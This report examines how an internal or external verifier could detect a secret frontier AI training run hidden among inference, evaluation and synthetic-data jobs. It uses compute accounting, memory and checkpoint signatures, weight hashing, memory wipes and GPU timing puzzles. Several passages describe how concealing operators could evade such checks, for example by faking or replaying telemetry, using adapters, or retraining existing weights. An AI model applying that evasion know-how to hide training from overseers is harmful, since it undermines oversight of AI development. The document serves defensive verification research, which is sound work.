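# Telling a hidden frontier training run from inference, evaluation and synthetic data work

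## The workloads and the question

A hidden training run is a large run that a few people inside an AI company carry out while the company's records list the work as answering customers, testing models, generating data or running small experiments. Whether it would go unnoticed depends on how much training differs from the company's other uses of the same chips, both in its physical effects and in the records it leaves. Researchers have measured that difference mainly for another purpose, checking whether states or cloud customers follow rules on AI development.

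### Clusters, jobs and the training step

AI companies do this work on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a node as a single computer, which may hold several accelerators, and a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work on one task together. Engineers submit work to a cluster as jobs. Each job reserves a number of accelerators for anything from minutes to months, and usually carries a label and an owner so that the company can charge the time to a budget. A job's declared work is the purpose given in these records.

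A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In a forward pass, the accelerators use the weights to compute an output from an input such as text. For a language model, the output is a prediction of the next token (a word or part of one). Inference consists only of forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged, while training changes them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update.

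The backward pass starts from the model's error on the training data and works back through the layers, finding for each weight how much a small change would raise or lower the error. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient. In the optimiser update, also called the optimiser step, the accelerators use the gradient to change the weights, in the simplest case by the rule

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

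where the learning rate is a small number that engineers choose. The cycle then starts again with fresh data. Engineers often add up the gradients from several batches before each update, so an ordinary run may contain many backward passes for every optimiser step.

According to Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, the backward pass takes about twice as many floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) as the forward pass. Training on a given text therefore takes roughly three times the arithmetic of reading it once, and software cannot hide the extra energy use from a meter. But an operator could use the same energy to run inference on three times as much text, so the ratio helps only a verifier who also knows how much text the model processed.

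A frontier training run needs thousands of accelerators. Usually, many groups of accelerators each process a different share of the data and must combine their gradients before the weights can change. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which power is high during the forward and backward passes and drops while the accelerators exchange gradients, about once a second. The accelerators stay synchronized because no step can finish before the slowest accelerator does. The rate at which the cycle repeats, called the iteration cadence, varies between runs with model size, the amount of data per step and the hardware. It also drifts within a run as chips overheat or network links become congested.

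### What an AI company runs on its accelerators

Pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset, gives the model most of its general ability. It is the easiest workload to describe from outside. Heim and colleagues expected frontier-scale training in 2024 to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between nodes and little communication with the internet. Companies then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller datasets, and through reinforcement learning.

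In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming work, and a scoring program or another model grades each attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment involves a backward pass. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore treat reinforcement learning as inference-heavy and assume that it uses accelerators less fully than pre-training does. Although such a run is training, many of its accelerators may spend much of the run doing the same work as a serving cluster.

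Serving is inference that answers live requests from users or customers. The accelerators first process the whole prompt in a short, intense burst called prefill, then produce the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode. Kimpson and colleagues note that serving software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step of decoding. The mix of work therefore keeps changing, and decoding does not settle into a steady rhythm like that of training. The amount of serving also depends on people outside the company, who send the requests and in many cases pay for the answers.

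Evaluation sweeps and synthetic data generation are both offline inference, in which no user is waiting for a response. In a sweep, a company runs a model through large sets of questions and tasks to measure its abilities, compare versions, or look for dangerous capabilities before release. In synthetic data generation, a model writes text, code or worked solutions that the company will later use for training. Since nobody is waiting, engineers can run either job in long blocks at full load, which from a distance probably resemble training more than live serving does. There is also no customer to confirm that the work took place.

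Small experiments differ from the other workloads because they are training. Researchers train small models, or train larger ones briefly, to learn which designs and datasets deserve a full run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took a minority of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A developer therefore has a lot of other work to hide a training run in, and what the verifier should look for depends on which kind of work the developer claims to be doing. A single backward pass contradicts records that list a cluster as serving customers. But if the records list two hundred small experiments, the verifier should expect backward passes and has to determine whether the two hundred jobs are really one larger training run.

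### What would have to be hidden, and from whom

The chips and the electricity would be hard to keep secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers from financial filings, analysts' figures and the companies' own statements. OpenAI itself had disclosed that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. People inside the companies know more. In the newsletter taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the company's most intense internal conversations are about how to allocate compute. An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows that staff follow these decisions closely. Half a dozen people familiar with the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the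 share of compute the company had promised it.

Colleagues can track how many accelerators a team holds in this way, but they are less likely to know what each job computes, and a hidden run would depend on their not knowing. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed et al. (2024) distinguish between unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training inside known ones. Much of what they propose for finding unauthorised data centres, such as satellite images and customs records, is of little use for detecting a run inside a building that appears in the company's own accounts. They also propose metering the energy that reaches a site to estimate the number of operations performed there, but the amount of work is not in dispute. The question is whether a verifier can tell when accelerators that are openly busy are doing something other than the declared work.

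Writing on the seizure of power suggests who might want to hide such a run. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use only internally, includes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually turn it to their own ends. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers hidden loyalties planted in AI models, rates nation-states as the most likely attackers but says that executives at frontier companies may face unprecedented temptation to subvert their systems during a sudden jump in capability. Neither scenario involves a secret training run, but people with such aims would have an obvious use for a model that nobody else had examined.

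Insiders hiding a frontier training run would have to keep it from colleagues who want the same chips, from safety staff, who can test only the models they know about, and from a board that depends largely on management's summaries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A handful of people keeps a secret better than a ministry, but they would have to run a frontier-scale job without help from most of the engineers who normally keep one going.

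### A state, a cloud customer and a company checking itself

In most of the relevant research, one state is checking another. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) discusses one proposed treaty, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a government determined to cheat. Their verifier cannot simply read the other side's code, because weights, algorithms and user data are among the things states and companies most want to protect. It relies on security features inside the chips, on devices that reveal little, such as network taps or power meters, and on whistleblowing, interviews and espionage. Gargiulo and Kulp make similar assumptions. Their verifier owns a current probe on the accelerator's power supply, and the operator (whoever controls the cluster and its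 software) owns everything else. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the operator knows the detection method, its threshold and the meter's specification.

A cloud firm checking a customer starts from a stronger position. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already hold billing records, which a customer can hardly alter, and commonly collect figures on power use and network traffic. By design, they do not normally see the customer's code or data. In Rahman and Tajdari's version of this setting, the customer controls its own programs but not the host operating system or the hardware, so it can change its workload but cannot falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari also consider an outside regulator checking a hardware owner. In that case, their method needs chips that stop the owner from tampering with telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself.

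When a company checks itself, the verifier may be able to read everything, including source code, job logs, stored weights and engineers' messages about a run. No treaty inspector would have that access. But the people under suspicion may control the logs, and it matters a great deal how much they control. Researchers who can only submit jobs are in much the same position as a cloud tenant. An executive who can direct the infrastructure team, or an administrator with the highest privileges, is closer to the hostile operator of the treaty literature. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could report telemetry without measuring it, or replay readings from authorised work. The staff who maintain the cluster may have no part in the scheme, though.

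Nearly all published tests concern the treaty and cloud settings. Heim and colleagues extend their proposals to compute providers inside AI firms, but they aim to stop a company from escaping outside rules by calling its usage internal, so the verifier is still an outsider. The physical findings should also apply to internal review, since a backward pass takes the same arithmetic whoever ordered it. Judgements about how accurate a method must be carry over less well. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for a cloud provider, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. An internal reviewer can read the job's code and talk to its owner, so a mistaken suspicion does much less harm. Still, at a company with a thousand large honest jobs a month, a 5% false-alarm rate (the share of honest work wrongly flagged as training) would mean about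 fifty inquiries a month, and the people running a hidden job would be prepared for an inquiry.

### Existence, survival and cost

Kimpson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of operator. A compliant operator runs only the inference it has declared. A benign operator trains without considering the detector. A concealing operator trains, knows how the detector works and changes the run to evade it. Comparing them gives three tests that apply to any trace of training, whether in memory, network traffic, telemetry or electrical power.

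Detection is possible only if a benign operator's training differs measurably from a compliant operator's inference. Researchers usually express this difference as the share of training they detect at a given false-alarm rate, and one figure means little without the other. The difference may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge in design, and reinforcement learning already mixes them within a single job.

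A detector also has to work when the operator is trying to hide the training run. Evidence on this is inherently weaker because researchers can test only the disguises they think of. The more careful experiments partly correct for this by training a detector on some disguises and testing it on one left out of its training. The score on the unfamiliar disguise is a better guide to how the detector would perform against operators with a strong reason to invent a new one.

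Kimpson and colleagues think the real question is whether training can be hidden without losing much speed or learning, since every distortion of its schedule reduces one or both. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the loss of speed on a single accelerator. Their four disguises cut the rate at which real training data went through the model by between 28% and 69%, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. At those rates, a run needs roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many accelerator-hours to process the same data. A state with spare capacity might accept that, but a small group inside a company would have to take the extra hours from chips its colleagues are already competing for, and would need a plausible declared purpose for all of those hours.

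## How large a hidden run would be beside ordinary use

A frontier training run takes so many accelerator-hours that a verifier could, in principle, find a hidden one by elimination. In this method, called compute accounting, the verifier calculates the most work the company's accelerators could have done in a period, subtracts the work it has confirmed, and checks whether enough remains for a hidden run. The verifier doesn't have to recognise training, but it does have to confirm nearly all the other work. The exact share depends on the size of the run relative to the fleet, meaning all the accelerators the company uses.

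### The subtraction

A fleet of 500,000 accelerators offers 1.08 billion accelerator-hours in 90 days, where an accelerator-hour is one accelerator available for one hour. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to convert hours into an amount of computation. A theoretical compute budget multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they were available and an assumed utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that real work achieves. A cloud provider can calculate it from billing records alone. An empirical compute budget starts from hardware measurements, such as on-chip counts of executed instructions, the flow of data to and from memory or, less precisely, power use. Both give an upper bound for any single job, because the theoretical budget covers everything the customer could have run and the empirical budget may include operations unrelated to that job.

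Much of the evidence for an AI company's total computing use comes from other firms. Anthropic rents its computing capacity mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has further deals with SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It has also built its own software to decide which work runs on which supplier's chips. The staff who control that software could mislabel a job or perhaps delete its record, but they could not easily change the suppliers' invoices. A hidden run would therefore leave billed hours that somebody has to account for.

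The verifier then subtracts the confirmed uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this would work under a treaty. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors check the entries, for example by re-running some of the work at a site both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this step non-trivial for most ways of classifying work. An internal reviewer has easier ways to check an entry, such as reading the code or comparing serving hours with the tokens customers received. But confirming that a job took place does not confirm all the hours in its record. If an evaluation sweep needed only half the accelerators listed for it, the verifier should not subtract the hours recorded for the other half.

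The last step is the comparison. Let T be the total accelerator-hours, V the verified hours, F the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u the highest utilisation a hidden run could plausibly reach. The accounts rule out a run of C FLOP if

(T − V) × 3,600 × F × u < C

An average value of u would be too lenient, because a well-engineered run needs fewer hours than an average one. Heim and colleagues also advise providers to estimate both the rate of computation and the total, because a customer could stay below the reporting threshold at each provider by training part of a model with one and continuing with another. Inside a company, the rate matters because spare hours in short gaps on scattered machines are much less useful for training than the same number of hours on one large cluster.

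### From model size to number of chips

The size of the run, C, follows from the size of the model and its training data. Suppose a model has N parameters, another word for weights. Processing one token takes about 2N FLOP, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much, or 4N. For D tokens of training data this gives

training compute ≈ 6ND
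inference compute ≈ 2N per token

Both formulas leave out the extra work of relating tokens to one another in long texts. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number in use. By these formulas, a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and learns from 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The same amount of compute would let the finished model read or write about 100 trillion tokens. Insiders who recorded the run as inference would have to account for that many tokens.

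A 2023 US executive order set 10²⁶ FLOP as its threshold for reporting a training run, which makes it a convenient example. The H100, an Nvidia accelerator, has a peak of 989 teraFLOP (10¹² FLOP) per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The figure is for dense arithmetic, without a shortcut that skips zeros. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 34% utilisation:

989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip
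10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000 chips

A hidden run of about 83 million accelerator-hours would use 7.6% of the hours of an illustrative fleet of 500,000 accelerators. To rule out such a run, a verifier would have to confirm how more than 92% of the fleet's hours were used.

Heim and colleagues estimate that the same amount of training would require around 60,000 H100s over the same 90 days at the same 34% utilisation. They do not give the peak speed they used, but their estimate implies about 630 teraFLOP per second per chip, or the full 989 at a utilisation of only 22%. The lower figure of 38,000 follows from the stated inputs and is safer for a verifier, because someone looking for 60,000 unexplained chips, 12% of the illustrative fleet, could dismiss a smaller gap that was still large enough for the run.

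Even 38,000 chips may be too high an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 teraFLOP per second in an 8-bit format, twice the 16-bit speed. Some developers already train models at 8-bit precision, and Denain and Wu list MiniMax-M2 as an example. If a run kept the same utilisation at the higher speed, it would need about 19,000 chips.

### The largest known run and five fleets

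Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies rarely publish such figures, so there may have been larger runs. On the assumptions above, a run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 191,000 H100s for 90 days, or 413 million accelerator-hours.

Epoch AI has also estimated how much capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, converting their chips into H100-equivalents. The table compares the median estimates with both sizes of run, treating one H100-equivalent as one H100.

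| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | Share needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 2.2% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2.4% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 3.2% | 16% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 3.8% | 19% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 6.2% | 31% |

A secret run of the record size would take at least a tenth of total capacity at each of these companies for three months. Colleagues who compete for chips would almost certainly notice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take between 2% and 6%, which would be much less conspicuous.

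These shares change from year to year. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the compute used in frontier language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If both trends continued for another year, a frontier run would rise from 11% of OpenAI's fleet to about 14%, while a run that stayed at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to under 3%. Insiders would then find it easier to hide a run the size of last year's frontier run, but not one at the new frontier.

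Spending gives a rough check on more recent fleets. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour for the Nvidia chips in their study. At those prices, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion, or 6% to 12% of that quarter's spending. The smaller run would cost $125 million to $250 million, at most 2.5%. Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's own chips, which may be cheaper, so either run could cost it less.

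Estimates of total computing capacity are too imprecise for outsiders to detect a hidden run by subtracting ordinary use. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, and the difference between those bounds is nearly five times the size of the Grok 4 run. The evidence on Anthropic's fleet conflicts. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but an estimate in an OpenAI memo put its electrical capacity at the end of that year at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but cannot settle on one.

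An internal verifier with invoices and an inventory avoids most of this uncertainty but still has to decide what belongs in the total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI reckons that including or excluding this capacity could change the estimates by around 10% to 25%. It adds that the developer may have no operational control over those machines. If so, insiders could not train on them, and including them would make a hidden run look like a smaller share of the fleet than it was.

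### How companies divide their compute

A fleet's declared uses determine which accounts could absorb a hidden run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference for its products and research and development, which had taken a higher share the year before. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates a 2025 split of about 60 to 40, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that serving customers took less than a third by the company's estimate.

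Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, the ones that produce released models, took 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Leaving out all of MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments involve more waiting, failed jobs and debugging.

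Suppose two thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development, and final runs take 10% to 23% of that share, as at those three companies. Experiments, synthetic data and other research would then take 50% to 60% of all the compute Anthropic buys. This largest use is also one of the hardest to check from outside, because no customer receives the results. A verifier who confirmed every serving hour and every official training run would still have about half the fleet to explain, several times what even the record run needs.

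Job records from real clusters could show what mix of work to expect. Heim and colleagues cite studies that Google, Microsoft and Alibaba published between 2019 and 2022 on technical data from their clusters, and some of that data is now public. It predates the present generation of AI companies, so it is more useful for developing methods than for establishing how much training or evaluation is normal. A verifier reading such records should add up chip time rather than count jobs. One training job of 10²⁶ FLOP takes as many accelerator-hours as ten million evaluation jobs that each use eight chips for an hour, so evaluations could make up almost all the jobs in a log even when training used nearly all the chip time.

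A hidden run would show more clearly in quarterly accounts than in annual ones. On a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, the Grok 4 run would take 11% of a quarter's accelerator-hours but only 2.7% of a year's. Insiders could reduce the quarterly share to 5.5% by halving the number of chips and training for 180 days. Runs have been getting longer anyway, which Epoch AI says accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A longer run on fewer chips would still use the same total accelerator-hours, so a verifier should carry unexplained hours forward from one quarter to the next.

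### Errors as large as the run

Uncertain utilisation is the most serious weakness, because a small error applies to the whole fleet. Suppose 450,000 of the 500,000 chips do the quarter's declared work at 34% utilisation while the other 50,000 train a secret model. If the records attribute the declared work to all 500,000, utilisation appears to be 30.6%, a 10% error that would not look strange to anyone. Yet 50,000 chips is 1.3 times the number needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. On OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, the same error would cover 174,000 chips, about nine tenths of the number needed for a run the size of Grok 4.

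Published assumptions about utilisation vary by much more than a tenth. Denain and Wu use 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. A verifier could not exclude a hidden run with estimates that loose. An internal reviewer can do better by measuring each large job and comparing it with others of the same kind. The reviewer can then trace an unexplained tenth of the fleet to particular jobs that ran more slowly than they should have, though whether this works depends on who controls the measurements.

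Idle chips cause a similar problem. If 8% of the illustrative fleet stands idle while researchers debug or wait for results, the idle hours alone exceed what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, so a check for hidden training can't rely on the company's word that those chips were idle. Idleness is one of the easier claims to test, because a chip draws considerably more power when it is working, as Heim and colleagues note.

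Recomputation affects verifiers who count operations instead of hours. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the computation rises from 6N to 8N FLOP per token. The chips' counters could then record 1.33 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a declared run of 10²⁶, and the total alone would not show whether the extra third was recomputation or a second job. Verifiers could use the training code to estimate how much recomputation to expect. Work repeated after a crash is harder to predict, although the logs record restarts.

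Scher and Thiergart warn against simplifying the accounts by ignoring clusters too small for a frontier run on their own, because distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Eight such groups would have enough chips for 10²⁶ FLOP, if their connections were fast enough.

Algorithmic progress reduces the size of the hidden run, and Scher and Thiergart also count it among the main difficulties. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability, the run would need 19,000 chips instead of 38,000, or 3.8% of the illustrative fleet. Insiders would have the company's newest methods before anyone outside and would not have to repeat the experiments behind them. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost, and insiders already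 have that knowledge.

Insiders could also start from weights the company already has. Further training with 1% of the compute of the Grok 4 run would take about 1,900 chips for 90 days, roughly 0.1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A run that small could not be detected through any realistic accounting. Accounting can help rule out a secret frontier model that insiders train from scratch, but it offers almost no protection against a secretly altered copy of an existing model.

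Disguising a run makes it larger, which helps the verifier. On a single accelerator, Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowdowns that multiplied the hours needed by roughly 1.4 to 3.3. If the same held for a whole cluster, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need between 54,000 and 126,000 chips, or 11% to 25% of the illustrative fleet. A detector that insiders can evade may still be worth having if evading it takes that many extra hours, all of which they would have to explain in the accounts.

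## What training keeps in memory and writes to storage

Accounts can show that chips were busy but not what they computed. An accelerator's memory offers more direct evidence, because training keeps several numbers for every weight, while inference keeps only the weight.

### Memory in training and in inference

During training, memory holds the weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations. Optimiser state is what the optimiser carries over from one step to the next. Most large language models train with Adam or a close relative, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how far to move the weight. Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the chips keep until the backward pass has used them.

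In mixed-precision training, the chips do most of their arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. They also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, because rounding to 16 bits would wipe out many of the small changes made at each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives:

| Stored in memory | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
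| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's average of squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB |
| All training state, before activations | 16 | 1.12 TB |

Inference needs only the first row, plus a cache of results for the tokens already processed, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

The training state is eight times the size of the weights used for inference, but the difference is hard to see on any single chip. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so two can just hold the 140 GB of weights for inference, at 70 GB each. If 1,024 chips share the training state evenly, each holds only 1.1 GB of it, and activations take up much of the remaining memory. During inference, the cache grows to fill the available space. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token takes about 0.33 MB of cache, so a server with eight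 H100s has room for about 1.5 million tokens after loading the weights. Serving software commonly reserves most of that space when it starts, before any requests arrive. Memory may therefore appear nearly full during both training and inference, although the reading can still serve as one input to a program that classifies jobs.

Some training needs barely more memory than inference. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones, called an adapter. At 16 bytes per parameter, an adapter with 200 million parameters adds 3.2 GB to the 140 GB that inference would need. Insiders couldn't build a new frontier model this way, but they could secretly alter a copy of an existing one.

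### Checking whether the weights change

Only training changes the weights, so a verifier can test for it with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a block of data. If the records say that a cluster is serving a particular model, the hash of the weights in its memory should match that model's hash at every check. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that any modification of the weights breaks the match. The verifier can compare the hashes without seeing the weights. Legitimate changes, such as a switch to a new version, should appear in the release records.

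The main obstacle to checking a model by its hash is that an insider who controls the machine could report the right hash without computing it. Speed is a smaller problem. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashed models in place in GPU memory, up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor could, and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for its largest model, which had 1.6 billion parameters. But it was designed to catch tampering before a model reaches the chip, and it assumes that the person running the check is honest.

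*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a check on operators who may cheat. The chip's own firmware, its built-in control software, would briefly halt work, copy the weights to storage and record their hash where the operator can't alter it. It would do this at random moments so that the operator couldn't swap in other weights just beforehand. An inspector would later read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the operator for the matching weights and an explanation of how they were produced.

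The sample of inspected chips can be small. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, inspecting just under 300 chips a year from a fleet of 500,000 would give a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the paper's formula. The formula assumes the hidden run uses its chips at full speed, but a real run would spread over more chips and be easier to catch.

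Nobody has deployed such firmware, and it would first have to find the weights. Different programs put them in different parts of memory, and some may soon scatter them on purpose. *CloakLM* (2026) describes a serving system that breaks up and shuffles weights in memory to make theft harder, which would also hinder a simple inspection. The open problems Baker and colleagues list include verifying the location of models and data when the operator may be trying to hide it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* treats inference as a particularly straightforward case for such snapshots.

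A matching hash also leaves the rest of the memory unchecked. An untouched copy of the declared model could sit beside another model in training, and training an adapter doesn't change the original weights. The verifier therefore needs an explanation for everything else in memory. A cryptographic proof that the declared weights produced a given output would avoid the need to examine the rest of the memory, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time required at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2. The proof would also cover only the outputs that the operator chose to declare.

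Declared small experiments need a different check, because their weights are supposed to change. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that hashes intermediate states during training, so that nobody can rewrite the record afterwards without detection. If a reviewer finds weights that match no declared model, a hash can't show where they came from. *Training Leaves Traces* describes a statistical comparison that can link a model to others derived from it, even after common kinds of further training. This could help a reviewer recognise an altered copy of the company's own model.

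### Filling memory so that nothing else fits

A verifier can also leave no room in memory for a hidden run's data. It makes the operator fill a machine's memory with data the verifier can predict, then asks for the contents of random locations. The deadline for each answer is too short for the machine to recompute the data or fetch it from elsewhere, so a machine that answers correctly must have overwritten whatever it held before.

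samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory. Scaling up from tests on a server with H200 accelerators, samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, leaving out its disks. With 15 TB of disks, the wipe could take more than 24 hours. A test drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second averaged 160 MiB per second over a full terabyte. A weekly wipe of memory alone would cost about 0.4% of a tray's working time, but one that included the disks would cost at least 14%.

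A wipe destroys a hidden run's progress only if no copy survives elsewhere. All the connected machines have to be full at the same time, or the operator could move data from one to another and back. Some memory also has to stay untouched to hold the operating system that runs the test. samdorey expects this remainder to be under 1 GiB. If that limit applies to each tray, 10,000 trays could still hold up to about 10 TB, enough for nine copies of the example model's training state.

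Timing might show which machine an answer came from. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* puts a read from local memory at about 100 nanoseconds and a fetch from another server at one to two microseconds. A nearby probe could in principle tell these apart, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a data-centre network.

### Timing tests on a machine nobody trusts

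In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) asked what a verifier could learn if neither the GPU nor the computer controlling it can be trusted. In their scheme, the verifier sends the GPU puzzles with unpredictable inputs and times the answers. If another job is using the same parts of the chip, the answers arrive late.

They tested four measurements. The first is a hash puzzle that the GPU can solve only by trying many inputs, each of which needs a lot of memory. In the second, the GPU squares large numbers repeatedly, and extra cores can't speed this up because each result depends on the last. The third uses matrix multiplications to occupy the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The fourth checks whether a large block of data is still in the GPU's own memory.

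The first three were clearly slower when a language model was running on the same GPU. The table gives average times in seconds. The first two measurements were made on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, and the third on an H100.

| Measurement | No model running | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hash puzzle | 19.0 | 33.3 | 51.6 |
| Repeated squaring | 5.1 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
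| Matrix multiplication | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The delay depends on the kind of arithmetic as well as the size of the model. A 12 GB version of Llama 2 slowed the squaring test to 6.0 seconds, a shorter time than with TinyLlama, which took up 2 GB. Times for the hash puzzle also vary enormously between attempts because solving it depends on luck, so Monfared and colleagues recommend collecting at least 20 or so solutions before drawing a conclusion.

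In the memory test, a 60 GB block of data sat on an H100 with 96 GB of memory. When the GPU had to fetch the block from the host computer's memory instead of its own, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, a delay that was easy to detect even over a remote connection. A 72-billion-parameter model that needed 48 GB could not fit beside the block, so the delay revealed that it was there. The test hardly slowed other work, whereas the three puzzles noticeably reduced the number of tokens a model could produce. But the block takes up most of the memory, which a legitimate serving job would use for its cache.

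Every background model was running inference. The experiments therefore show that a verifier can distinguish a busy GPU from an idle one, but not whether the same tests could distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues also set no thresholds and report no error rates.

The tests look more useful for checking chips that the records list as idle, where the puzzles' overhead hardly matters. But Monfared and colleagues accept that another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one under test. This is a serious weakness inside an AI company, which may own hundreds of thousands of identical GPUs. To rule out substitutes, the verifier would have to test all the supposedly idle chips at once.

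### Checkpoints and training data

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint of its state to storage so that it can restart after a failure. The checkpoint includes the weights and optimiser state but can leave out the gradients. For the example model, leaving them out reduces the state from 16 bytes per parameter to 14, or 980 GB in total. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a checkpoint size of 912 GB for a model of this size and 5.29 TB for one with 405 billion parameters. Dell's *Storage performance* reports a 1.1 TB checkpoint for Llama 2 70B, which took three minutes and 28 seconds to write.

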